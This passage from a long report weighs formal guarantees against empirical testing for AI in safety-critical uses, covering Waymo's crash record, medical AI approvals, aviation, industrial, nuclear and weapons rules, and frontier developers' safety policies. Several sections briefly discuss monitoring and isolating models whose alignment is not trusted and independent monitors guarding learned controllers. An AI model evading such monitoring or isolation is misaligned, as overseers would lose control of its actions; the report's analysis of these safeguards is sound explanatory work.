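| Proof costs 5 and takes one month | 15 | 90% | 0.17% | 0.0017% |
| Specification misses half the danger | 170 | 45% | 3.8% | 0.038% |

The main drawback of requiring formal guarantees is that they delay deployment, so cheap AI-written proofs strengthen the case for requiring them much more if they also save time. An incomplete specification can cancel the benefit of these proofs.

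The guarantee must also be worth its extra cost over testing. Suppose a month of tests costs 10 directly and 20 in total, and halves the chance of disaster. Choosing the guarantee instead costs 150 more and removes a further 40 percent of the original chance. If a disaster would cause a loss of 10,000, the guarantee is worthwhile only if the original chance exceeds 3.75 percent, about twice the threshold if testing were not an option.

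These calculations assume that whoever decides counts the whole loss. Suppose the loss is 1,000,000 and its chance is 1 percent, but the deployer expects to pay only a hundredth of it. A guarantee priced at 170 would prevent an expected loss of 9,000, but only 90 of that would fall on the deployer, so the guarantee wouldn't seem worth buying. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona who had never agreed to take part in a test. Lawsuits and insurance can shift some of the loss back to the deployer, but a company can't pay out more than it has. Regulators can be too cautious, since the public is more likely to blame them for a disaster than for the deaths that an earlier release would have prevented.

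The chance of disaster is usually unknown, and testing can't establish it when the possible loss is large. If the hospital's assistant makes 200 recommendations a day for ten years, a lifetime chance of 0.019 percent is about one disaster in 4 billion recommendations. By the 3/n rule, showing that the rate is no higher would take about 12 billion cases without a disaster, so the hospital has to estimate the chance by judgement. If it thinks 0.001 percent and 0.1 percent are equally likely, the average is about 0.05 percent, which is above 0.019 percent, so the guarantee is worth its cost. That result depends on the higher figure, so the hospital needs a reason for choosing it. Without that requirement, anyone could justify any guarantee by imagining a large enough loss.

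An irreversible loss strengthens the case for waiting, because the deployer can still release the system later but can't undo the disaster. Even with a guarantee, though, the risk may be too high to justify release. Suppose the system would be worth 10 a month for the next ten years, a disaster would mean a loss of 1,000,000, and the guarantee cuts the chance of disaster to a tenth of its original level. After paying for the guarantee, the deployer gains 1,030 before counting the remaining risk. If the original chance of disaster is above about 1 percent, the expected loss from the remaining risk is greater than that gain, and the deployer should not release the system.

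Deaths during a delay are irreversible too, so treating every irreversible loss as unacceptable would rule out both waiting and releasing. It may be easier to reduce the possible loss than to obtain a guarantee. If a cap and a nurse's check reduce the worst outcome from 1,000,000 to 10,000, the chance of disaster must be a hundred times higher before the guarantee is worthwhile.

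## Which safety-critical uses were approved without a guarantee?

Regulators have already let driverless taxis carry passengers in American cities and diagnostic programs examine patients without a formal guarantee, even though a mistake can kill someone or blind a patient. These are the strongest cases for relying on empirical evidence, and the taxis have produced the most data.

### Waymo's crash record

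Waymo runs the leading robotaxi service in the United States. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and other Waymo researchers, is the main peer-reviewed study of how often the cars crash. It covers 56.7 million miles that the cars drove without a human driver, up to January 2025.

It is hard to compare Waymo fairly with human drivers because Waymo has to report even minor scrapes, while the police never hear about many human crashes. Kusano and colleagues therefore compared only crashes with a reported injury, an inflated airbag, or a suspected serious injury or death. They calculated the human rates from police reports and mileage estimates for the same places, types of vehicle and types of road, and gave more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. They included Waymo's crashes regardless of who was at fault.

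They also counted crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. The rate per driver is the right comparison for a robotaxi fleet, which records only its own cars' miles. Using one crash per 200 miles as the human rate would make the robotaxis look twice as dangerous as they are.

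The Waymo cars had significantly lower rates of all three kinds of crash than the human benchmark. At intersections, they had 96 percent fewer injury crashes (confidence interval 87 to 99 percent) and 91 percent fewer airbag crashes (76 to 98 percent). None of the 11 types of crash was significantly more common. The cars had 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries, though Waymo noted that this figure came from a small number of events.

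The fleet has since driven much further, and Waymo's own data to June 2026 cover 271.3 million driverless miles. They show 82 percent fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark and 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. The 95 percent reduction amounts to 55 fewer crashes, which implies that Waymo had about 3 where human drivers would have had about 58. Chance probably doesn't explain the gap, since the 95 percent confidence interval for a count of 3 only reaches about 9.

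The 82 percent reduction depends partly on an estimate that 32 percent of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for these crashes. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74 percent, which is still large. The benchmark for serious injuries has no such correction.

### Deaths

Waymo has now driven almost as far as the 275 million death-free miles in RAND's calculation, but its cars have been involved in fatal crashes. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. That September a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo, and another car then struck and killed him.

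Neither death seems to have been the Waymo's fault, but both should be counted because the human death rate also includes deaths in crashes that weren't the driver's fault. With two deaths in 271.3 million miles, the 95 percent upper limit on Waymo's death rate is about 2.3 per 100 million miles, roughly twice the national rate of 1.09 that RAND used. Waymo would have to drive about 580 million miles in total with no further deaths to bring the limit down to the national rate. Even then the comparison would be rough, because the national rate includes freeways and country roads.

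Waymo's cars have far fewer crashes that seriously injure people, so it is reasonable to believe that they also cause fewer deaths, but the number of deaths can't yet confirm this.

### Independent checks

Quartz reports that critics want more evidence that doesn't come from Waymo or its partners. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, supplied some in July 2026. Its paper *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), still a preprint, compared federal reports of driverless crashes with state police records. According to Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement*, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles of the kind people usually report to the police, against 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower, over nearly 50 million miles.

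The results for single cities are less consistent. Carrier Management (2026) reports reductions of 76 percent in Phoenix and 35 percent in San Francisco, and a 4 percent increase in Austin, where the sample was small. In Waymo's own data, San Francisco has the largest reduction in injury crashes of any city (90 percent). The two analyses cover different periods and kinds of crash, so they don't contradict each other, but a single city's result depends a lot on what the researchers count.

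*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types among driverless and human-driven cars, so it doesn't rely on Waymo's mileage. This comparison can't show how often either kind of car crashes, but the pattern agrees with Waymo's finding that its cars are especially good at avoiding crashes at intersections and crashes that involve no other vehicle.

Streetsblog USA (2026) raises a different objection, that the average human driver is far too low a standard because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo answers that its data measure the effect of adding its cars to the roads as they are. It also says that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate in the same way. Both points seem right. A car that beats the average driver makes the roads safer, but it could still be worse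 than the careful driver some passengers would otherwise have hired.

### What the crash figures leave out

Waymo's comparison covers surface streets in cities the company has mapped in advance. It excludes crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, because police records also leave out vehicles that weren't touched. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a crash that this rule would exclude. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it was not supposed to drive, and it stopped in a traffic lane. A car that swerved around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet.

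That case was unusual. Understanding AI examined 78 Waymo crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that injured somebody or set off an airbag, and in 48 of them another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. When a Waymo contributed to a crash, the mistake was usually too much caution, such as stopping in a bad place.

Other dangerous behaviour never appears in crash statistics because it happens not to cause a crash. The Austin school district recorded 19 violations by Waymo cars around school buses. In one, a car stopped for a bus, then moved off while a student was crossing the street. Waymo recalled over 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 to fix the software. Most of the violations known to federal regulators happened after Waymo said it had finished the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. In November 2026, the regulators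 opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

The same thing happened with construction zones. Waymo suspended freeway rides and recalled nearly 3,900 cars after its cars drove into freeway construction zones in April and May 2026, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. On November 5, three of its cars entered a closed section of Route 101 where a crew was working. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its cars there an "imminent hazard to public safety".

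Nobody was hurt in the November incidents, and the ban doesn't contradict the company's figures, because those figures exclude freeways. But the case shows how easily a very good record in one setting can lead people to trust a system in another. It also shows why a tester should restart the count after a repair, since Waymo's first corrections for both school buses and roadworks left some of the problem in place.

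A Waymo also struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026. The child had run out from behind a double-parked car and had only minor injuries. Federal agencies are investigating. This one does count as an injury crash, but crash rates can't show whether an attentive person would have slowed down in time in this particular case.

### How the first miles were justified

None of this record existed when Waymo first removed the human driver. In 2019 its cars drove 6.1 million miles with trained operators who could take over, and by September 2020 they had driven only 65,000 miles without a human driver, according to *Autonomous Vehicles and Vulnerable Road-Users*. At today's benchmark for Phoenix, human drivers would have about 0.13 injury crashes in 65,000 miles, so driving that far without an injury crash would have been almost no evidence of safety.

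The supervised miles were more useful. When an operator took over, Waymo simulated what the car would have done otherwise and counted any simulated collisions alongside the real ones. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) says the 6.1 million miles were enough to detect moderate to large differences in the rate of minor collisions. Severe collisions are much rarer, so the same mileage could show much less about them.

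Waymo had to fill that gap by argument. It says that it uses a safety case to decide, before release, whether a version of its software is safe enough, and uses crash statistics only to check that decision afterwards. As part of the evidence, it compares its software's collision avoidance with that of a modelled driver who is sober and watching the road. This is a stricter standard than the average driver, but the comparison covers only the traffic conflicts that somebody has thought to reproduce.

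California didn't require statistical proof either. A manufacturer must test its cars with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to deploy them. *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026) reports that rules approved in April 2026 require 50,000 miles at each stage for an ordinary car. By the 3/n rule, 50,000 miles without an injury crash show only that the injury crash rate is below 60 per million miles, which is about 16 times the human benchmark in Waymo's data. The mileage requirement can therefore rule out a very unsafe car, but regulators have to rely on other evidence to approve a good one.

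### What the United Nations asks for instead of proof

Governments have since written this approach into international rules. On June 24, 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless cars, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules include Global Technical Regulation No. 26, which makes a safety case central to approval.

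According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's analysis, the draft required the manufacturer to state the conditions in which the car would operate, including the roads, speeds and weather. The manufacturer also had to run a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling hazards from development through to use, which internal and outside auditors had to examine periodically. It then had to argue, with evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads, that the remaining risk was not unreasonable. Once the cars were in use, it had to monitor them, report dangerous events to the authorities and revise its list of hazards.

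Under the rules, a manufacturer has to show that its simulator is credible and explain its limits, and the authorities can demand more tests if they aren't convinced. A simulator can run millions of dangerous encounters that are too rare to wait for or too harmful to stage on a road, but it is open to the same doubts as a world model.

The regulation requires that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", but the manufacturer doesn't have to prove that the system never will, and there is no maximum failure rate. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* describes the standard as performance at least as good as that of a competent human driver. That is a stricter standard than matching the average driver, but it is harder to measure because official statistics don't sort drivers by competence.

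The regulation's main weakness is that it doesn't define "unreasonable" numerically, so two authorities could disagree about the same safety case. Its main advantage is flexibility, since a fixed list of tests would go out of date and manufacturers could tune their cars to pass it. Someone who wants a guarantee could fairly say that the regulation requires a stated setting, explicit claims and written assumptions, as a guarantee would, but doesn't require a bound.

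Each country decides whether to adopt the regulation, and Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly won't put the text into law. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles under federal safety standards, while European authorities approve a vehicle before it goes on sale.

### A diagnosis without a doctor

The FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first autonomous diagnostic AI in the United States, in April 2018 after a clinical trial. IDx-DR examines photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness, and reports a result without a doctor interpreting the image.

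Michael Abràmoff and colleagues published the trial that year. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care clinics. Clinic staff photographed each patient's eyes, and the system decided whether the patient had more than mild disease. A specialist reading centre made the same judgement from more detailed images. Before the trial, the researchers set thresholds of 85 percent for sensitivity (the share of diseased patients the system detects) and 82.5 percent for specificity (the share of other patients it correctly clears).

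Of the 819 patients with complete results, 198 had the disease, and the system detected 173 of them. It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621. After adjusting for how they had recruited patients, the researchers put sensitivity at 87.2 percent and specificity at 90.7 percent, both high enough to pass. But the confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8 to 91.2 percent, so the true figure could be slightly below the required 85 percent.

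IDx-DR missed about one diseased patient in eight, an error rate far too high for a flight computer. That rate was acceptable because many patients would otherwise have had no eye examination, and because the disease usually progresses slowly. Patients the system clears are told to return in a year, so a later examination may catch what it missed. The modest accuracy target also made the trial affordable, since a few hundred patients were enough to test it.

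The trial measured agreement with specialists but not whether fewer people went blind, which would have taken years and many more patients to measure. The correspondingly narrow authorisation covered adults with diabetes who had no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and it required clinics to use a particular camera.

### Most medical AI has less evidence than this

By mid-2025 the FDA had listed more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI. To bring most of them to market, the manufacturer had to show that the device was substantially equivalent to one already on sale, which often takes no new clinical trial.

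In 2025, John Lin and colleagues published a review of the FDA's public summaries for 691 AI devices cleared up to July 2023. Only six summaries described a randomised trial, and 53 described a prospective study, which collects new cases instead of using old records. Three included patient outcomes. Some manufacturers may have done studies that the summaries don't mention, but a hospital choosing a device would have had to find them elsewhere.

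Another analysis from 2025, by Branden Lee and colleagues, covered 950 devices authorised up to November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them, in 182 recalls, and about 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The most common reason was an error in diagnosis or measurement. A recall often means a software correction, so the 60 devices were not necessarily all dangerous. But more testing before authorisation would probably have caught some of the problems that appeared so soon afterwards.

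These figures make medicine a weaker precedent for relying on testing. Advocates of testing can point to IDx-DR, which earned its approval with a well-designed trial, but regulators accepted most devices on the list with less evidence than a serious advocate of testing would want. Approval without a guarantee therefore doesn't show that the evidence was good enough.

Updates are a further difficulty because a trial tests only one version of a program. The FDA addresses this with predetermined change control plans, under guidance it finalised in December 2024. The manufacturer lists in advance the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one and what would count as a failure. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again, but a significant change outside the plan generally needs a new review. This works for a program that will learn from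 more scans of the same kind. It would be hard to write such a plan for the hospital's insulin assistant if an outside developer replaced the underlying language model every few months.

### Why these systems could be approved

In both fields, people already did the job, and their error rates had been measured. A regulator could therefore ask whether the machine was at least as good as people, which is much easier to answer than how safe it is in absolute terms. Human failures were also frequent enough to test against. In Waymo's data, human drivers have about one serious-injury crash per 5 million miles, a distance that a large fleet covers quickly.

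The harms were mostly visible too. A crash leaves a damaged car and often a police report. A missed eye disease is harder to notice, so the IDx-DR researchers needed specialists to examine every patient again. Without such a check, a clinic might take years to learn that its system was missing cases.

Regulators first approved each system only for conditions like those in which it had been tested, then expanded the approval in steps. Until November 2025, Waymo's permit in Northern California covered only the San Francisco Peninsula and San Jose, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. Waymo now operates in 15 cities, and California reviewed its passenger safety plan again in August 2026, when the company wanted to cover a larger area and use a new type of vehicle. Expanding in steps limited the number of early mistakes, and each step produced data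 for the next. Adding freeways was a much bigger step than adding another suburb, because closed lanes and workers on foot next to fast traffic are rare on the streets where the cars had built their record.

Finally, the authorities could withdraw permission. The DMV had earlier suspended both driverless permits held by Waymo's rival Cruise after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023. Since April 2026 it has also been able to impose narrower limits on a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or the weather its cars drive in, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. This let it remove Waymo from freeways while the rest of the service kept running. Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide and, on November 19, filed a recall over closed freeway lanes before the software fix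 was finished. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the recall covered the entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles.

The power to withdraw approval helps only if the first failures are small enough to survive and somebody acts on them. California's ban came six days after the cars entered the closure on Route 101, but almost six months after similar incidents in May.

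## Where does the lack of a guarantee keep AI out?

California let Waymo expand one area at a time and could revoke its freeway access when its cars made mistakes there. Aviation authorities can't treat an airliner's flight controls this way, because the first mistake might kill everyone on board. In fields like this, machine learning is hardly used for the most critical functions, for reasons that vary by field. The required failure rate may be too low for any test to demonstrate. The rules may require engineers to trace every part of a design to a written requirement, which they can't do for a trained network. Or regulators may be cautious without having said what evidence would satisfy them.

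### One failure in a billion flight hours

Aviation authorities derived their strictest requirement from accident records. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system faults caused about a tenth of these accidents. The authorities wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one accident from system faults every 10 million hours. They assumed that an airliner has about 100 system failures that could each cause a catastrophe, and divided the allowance equally among them. Each failure may therefore happen at most once in a billion hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour.

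Less serious failures are allowed to happen more often. Engineers give each component an assurance level based on the worst effect its failure could have, and higher levels require more work to show that the component is sound. In a March 2024 concept paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) used these levels to limit where it would initially accept machine learning. The table lists those limits alongside how much failure-free flying the 3/n rule would require.

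| Worst effect of a failure | Assurance level | Highest failure rate per flight hour | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | Machine learning EASA would accept at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | None |
| Hazardous | B | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | None |
| Major | C | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | Trained on labelled examples only |
| Minor | D | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | Trained on labelled or unlabelled data |

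A hundred airliners each flying 3,000 hours a year would need one year of testing for level C, a century for level B and 10,000 years for level A. EASA's limit therefore falls about where testing stops being practical, although EASA doesn't justify it that way. It says the industry has little operational experience with its guidance, and there are no accepted methods yet for some of the hardest objectives at the top levels. It promises to revisit the limit when experience has grown, but doesn't say how much experience would be enough. So even aviation, which has the most exact numbers, excludes AI partly out of caution, without a stated threshold.

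### Code that engineers can trace

The billion-hour figure applies to an aircraft's systems, not to software by itself. The main standard for airborne software, DO-178C, explicitly assigns no failure rate to software developed to a given level, as Daniels and Tudor (2022) point out in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. Authorities rely instead on how engineers develop the software.

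Under DO-178C, engineers write down what the software must do, refine those requirements until a programmer can turn them into code, and link the code to the requirements it serves. They test every requirement and record which parts of the code the tests ran. Code that no test has run may do something the requirements don't call for, so they must explain or remove it.

Suppose an aircraft's camera system uses a neural network to find the runway. The program that runs the network is short, and each line has an obvious purpose, such as multiplying two lists of numbers. But the network recognises runways because of its millions of parameters, and no engineer can say which requirement a particular parameter serves. Recording which code the tests ran is also nearly useless, since processing a single photograph runs almost all of it. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a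 presentation by the two bodies that write the industry's standards, describes the same gap, in which the machine produces the detailed design and people can't trace it directly to the functions the aircraft needs.

Daniels and Tudor illustrate the value of tracing with a program that mishandles 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it could run for 35,040 hours without a failure, then fail the next day. A reviewer who reads the code has a fair chance of noticing the missing leap day, but nobody can review a neural network's parameters this way.

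The two obstacles reinforce each other. If engineers can't gain confidence in a network by tracing its design, they have to rely on tests, and tests can't show a failure rate as low as 10⁻⁹. A regulator who waived the tracing rule would have nothing to replace it with at level A.

### What aviation regulators propose instead

EASA's substitute is "learning assurance". Developers would have to define the conditions in which the system will operate and show that the training data are correct and represent those conditions. They would also have to show that the model performs well enough on new data and in all foreseeable conditions. This is much better organised than an ordinary evaluation, but the evidence about the model's behaviour still comes mostly from tests.

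EASA has already applied its concept papers to individual certification projects through special conditions. General rules are taking longer. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 and apply the framework to each area of aviation. When EASA (2026) described its recent work to Asian and Pacific regulators in September 2026, it listed the first proposal but not the second.

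EASA's 2024 paper covered AI that assists people or works under their oversight. A draft that EASA (2026) released in June adds systems that operate with a person supervising remotely or with nobody present. It also covers reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned blog post about the draft, reports that a system that makes flying safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower than usual, unless its failure could be catastrophic. This rule would partly answer the complaint that regulators count only the harm a new system might do.

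The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is at an earlier stage. Its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* states that AI must be shown to be safe before it is used in aviation, and that this is difficult for systems that learn instead of following a design. *Technical Discipline*, a page on the FAA's machine-learning research, acknowledges that traditional design assurance can't establish the safety of such systems. The roadmap also separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in use, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting. The FAA worries that learning AI could get worse and lose the safety it started with, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*.

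Both regulators have been waiting for ED-324/ARP6983, a joint standard from a committee that SAE International and EUROCAE formed in 2019. The August 2025 draft covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stay frozen afterwards, and it can't be used above level C. For ground systems such as air traffic control, it goes one level further than EASA's 2024 paper, so a developer could meet the industry standard with a system that EASA wouldn't accept. An early ballot drew about 1,800 comments. The committee had hoped to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed the standard as a draft in late October, with a target of 31 December. The committee's study of reinforcement learning is due in mid-2027.

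The uses under discussion are modest compared with flying the aircraft. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists spotting other aircraft and runways through a camera, inspecting parts, assessing trainee pilots, managing traffic flow and finding debris on runways. EASA's 2024 paper works through examples such as a system that suggests radio frequencies to the pilot and one, developed with Boeing, that taxis the aircraft. In most of these uses, a person or another system can correct a mistake. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* also describes today's AI as decision support.

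Ground-based AI tools are also disputed. In October 2026, Democratic lawmakers asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to review how the FAA had assessed the risks of its own AI-driven air traffic tool (Johnsson, 2026, *Democratic lawmakers take aim at FAA's new AI-driven air traffic tool*). The FAA both deploys and regulates this tool, which makes an outside check more valuable.

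### Factories and railways

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for industrial safety systems, such as the cut-off that stops a press when a hand comes too close. It has four safety integrity levels, or SILs. For a function that runs continuously, SIL 1 requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, and SIL 4 fewer than one per 100 million. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, calculate that showing that a system meets these limits with 95 percent confidence takes 300,000 hours without a failure at SIL 1 and 300 million at SIL 4. Unlike DO-178C, IEC 61508 accepts statistical testing as evidence about software.

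The standard's 2010 edition lists AI as a software design technique only for correcting faults. It makes no recommendation for or against this technique at SIL 1 and marks it "not recommended" at SIL 2 to 4, so an engineer who uses it at those levels has to justify the choice. EN 50128, the 2011 European standard for rail software, advised against the same technique from SIL 1 upwards. EN 50716 replaced that standard in 2023.

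These entries are narrower than a ban on machine learning, though people sometimes read them as one, and they predate most of modern deep learning. The bigger obstacle is everything else the standards call for at the higher levels, including detailed requirements, a structured design and tests linked to both. A learned component at SIL 1 might pass a long enough test and still fit poorly with these demands, and at SIL 4 it would also need an impractical amount of testing.

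ISO and IEC have since published a technical report on AI and functional safety, ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024). It sorts AI by how well existing safety methods work on it and by how much a safety function depends on it. Some AI is simple enough for the existing standards, some needs extra methods, and for some no known methods are enough. This is more useful than a blanket "not recommended", but the report is only guidance, so assessors don't have to accept a system that follows it. The EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023, which is binding, allows learned safety components but requires an outside body to assess those whose behaviour evolves through machine learning.

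Engineers usually keep the AI out of the safety function, as with the factory robot and its separate cut-off. On a railway, a camera system can warn the driver of an obstacle while conventional signalling keeps the trains apart.

### Nuclear plants

A reactor protection system shuts the reactor down when conditions become dangerous. It rarely has to act, so engineers measure its failures per demand instead of per hour, which makes the target rates much easier to reach. Testers could simulate enough emergencies to check even the limit of 1 failure in 10,000 demands originally set for the software at Sizewell B. The required rate alone therefore doesn't rule out a learned protection system, but someone would have to show that the simulated emergencies resemble real ones, and there are very few real ones to compare them with.

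The stronger obstacle is the nuclear industry's own design standards, which require predictable and thoroughly documented software for reactor protection. In September 2024, regulators in the United States, Britain and Canada published joint advice on AI. They advised developers to start from existing nuclear standards and to consider how serious a failure would be and how independently the AI acts. They did not ban AI from protection systems or set a failure rate for it. An applicant could read all of this and still not know what evidence would be enough for a protection system. Plants have started with other uses. At Diablo Canyon in California, for instance, staff use generative AI to search technical documents.

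### Weapons

US rules on autonomous weapons set no maximum failure rate. The 2023 version of the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires developers to verify the hardware and software and test the weapon under realistic conditions, including against opponents who adapt. The weapon must stay within the time and area its commander intended, and if it can't, it must break off or ask for instructions. If machine learning changes how the weapon operates, it must be tested again. Senior officials must approve many such weapons before development and again before use. The directive allows autonomous weapons that meet these conditions, provided that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

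"Appropriate" is open to interpretation, and in early 2026 Anthropic and the department disagreed about who should decide what it allows. Anthropic refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involvement. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that autonomous weapons might one day be important for defence but that today's leading models weren't reliable enough for them. He offered to work with the department on improving their reliability. The department insisted that it be free to use the models for any lawful purpose. It said that it didn't intend to use AI for weapons without human involvement, but objected to a supplier deciding what the military could lawfully do. It then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic went to court.

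Anthropic and the department disagreed more about authority than about reliability. Anthropic didn't base its public case on a particular failure rate, and the department didn't base its own on evidence that the models were good enough. Anthropic was cautious without setting a threshold and, unusually for a developer, imposed that caution on a willing customer. A threshold would also be hard to test, because an enemy would search for the weapon's failures.

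### Advice, frozen models and monitors

Giving AI an advisory role is probably the most common way around these obstacles. Errors then do less harm, so weaker evidence is enough, but only if the person being advised can recognise bad advice in time. A controller with ten seconds to judge a suggested route is a much weaker safeguard than an engineer with an afternoon to check a suspected crack. EASA (2026) warns that people may trust a system too much or too little, and that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough by itself.

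EASA applies the same reasoning to software tools. If someone fully and independently verifies a tool's output, the tool may not need approval. An AI that writes code with a machine-checked proof could benefit from this, though someone would still have to check the specification.

Freezing the model keeps last year's test results relevant to this year's system, but doesn't make the parameters any easier to trace. Deployers can't rely on freezing if they rent a model that its developer regularly replaces.

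A proven monitor is the best prospect for giving AI real control, because the monitor's own code can meet the traditional rules. Aviation engineers often assign a component a lower assurance level if an independent one protects against its failure. However, EASA's 2024 paper rules out reducing the assurance level of any item within a machine-learning component. On a strict reading, a learned controller for a level A function couldn't qualify at level C, even with an excellent monitor. The rule is understandable while experience is limited, since the monitor might miss the same hazard as the network. But it removes much of the incentive to build a monitor, and it seems a good candidate for early revision.

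### Conventional software is rarely proven either

These fields already accept ordinary software without a guarantee, which is a fair objection to keeping AI out for lack of one. Ladkin and Littlewood note that IEC 61508 sets a required reliability for a safety function but doesn't require anyone to demonstrate that the function's software achieves it. They know of very few cases in which anyone has demonstrated this adequately. They also know of process-control software that European plants use widely even though it wasn't developed to the standard. A supplement to DO-178C lets engineers replace some tests with proofs but doesn't require them to.

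Conventional software can also behave in ways its makers don't expect. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a program whose developer assured the assessors that it didn't depend on satellite positioning in any way. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly. Tracing also doesn't help when the requirement itself is wrong, as it was for the Airbus at Warsaw and the Boeing 737 MAX. In two crashes that killed 346 people, the 737 MAX's flight-control software pushed the nose down because of one faulty sensor. In 2003, American Patriot batteries, whose software was conventional, mistook two friendly aircraft for missiles and shot them down.

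The objection is right that these fields are not a precedent for demanding formal guarantees, since none of them generally demands one. At the highest levels, they require a design that people can read and a disciplined process for producing it, supported by decades of experience with systems built the same way. Nobody has shown that this process achieves 10⁻⁹, and regulators don't always trust it alone. Daniels and Tudor report that EASA won't accept the process as the only protection against a common error that could disable all of an aircraft's flight controls.

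The objection is weaker as a reason to admit AI. Equal treatment would mean asking for evidence as convincing as the evidence for conventional software, in whatever form engineers can produce it. A large neural network has neither a readable design nor the long record, so equal treatment wouldn't get it into a level A system. For small networks with few inputs, such as the collision-avoidance prototypes, proofs could supply part of the evidence.

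## How are general-purpose AI models released without a guarantee?

Regulators can at least state how rarely a flight computer must fail, because it has one job, but a general-purpose language model has thousands of uses, most of which its developer can't foresee. In the United States and the European Union, no authority has to approve such a model before its release, so the developer decides whether to release it, mostly under rules it wrote itself.

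### Thresholds and safeguards

Leading developers publish these rules as safety policies. A typical policy sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. The developer tests whether a new model has reached a threshold and, if so, adds safeguards. The early policies compared in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* also set conditions for halting development or deployment if the safeguards weren't good enough.

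OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches the lower threshold, "High" capability, could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before deploying it. A model that reaches the higher threshold, "Critical" capability, could open up new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development too. The safeguards have to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but OpenAI doesn't specify what failure rate would meet that standard.

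Under its framework, OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. A wrong insulin dose would probably not qualify, since hospitals made dosing errors long before AI. A model can therefore pass the framework's tests without anyone having checked it for the errors that matter most to a hospital.

A new OpenAI model also has to pass a safety review at each of three stages, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). OpenAI first trains and tests the model in isolated environments, then lets employees use it, and finally releases it. In the first stage, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it doesn't yet trust the model's alignment. An internal safety group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

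Developers can change their thresholds. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Developers may have good reasons for such changes, since they wrote the first thresholds before they had seen models this capable. But a company can also change a threshold just as its models approach it.

### What Anthropic claimed about Claude Opus 5.5

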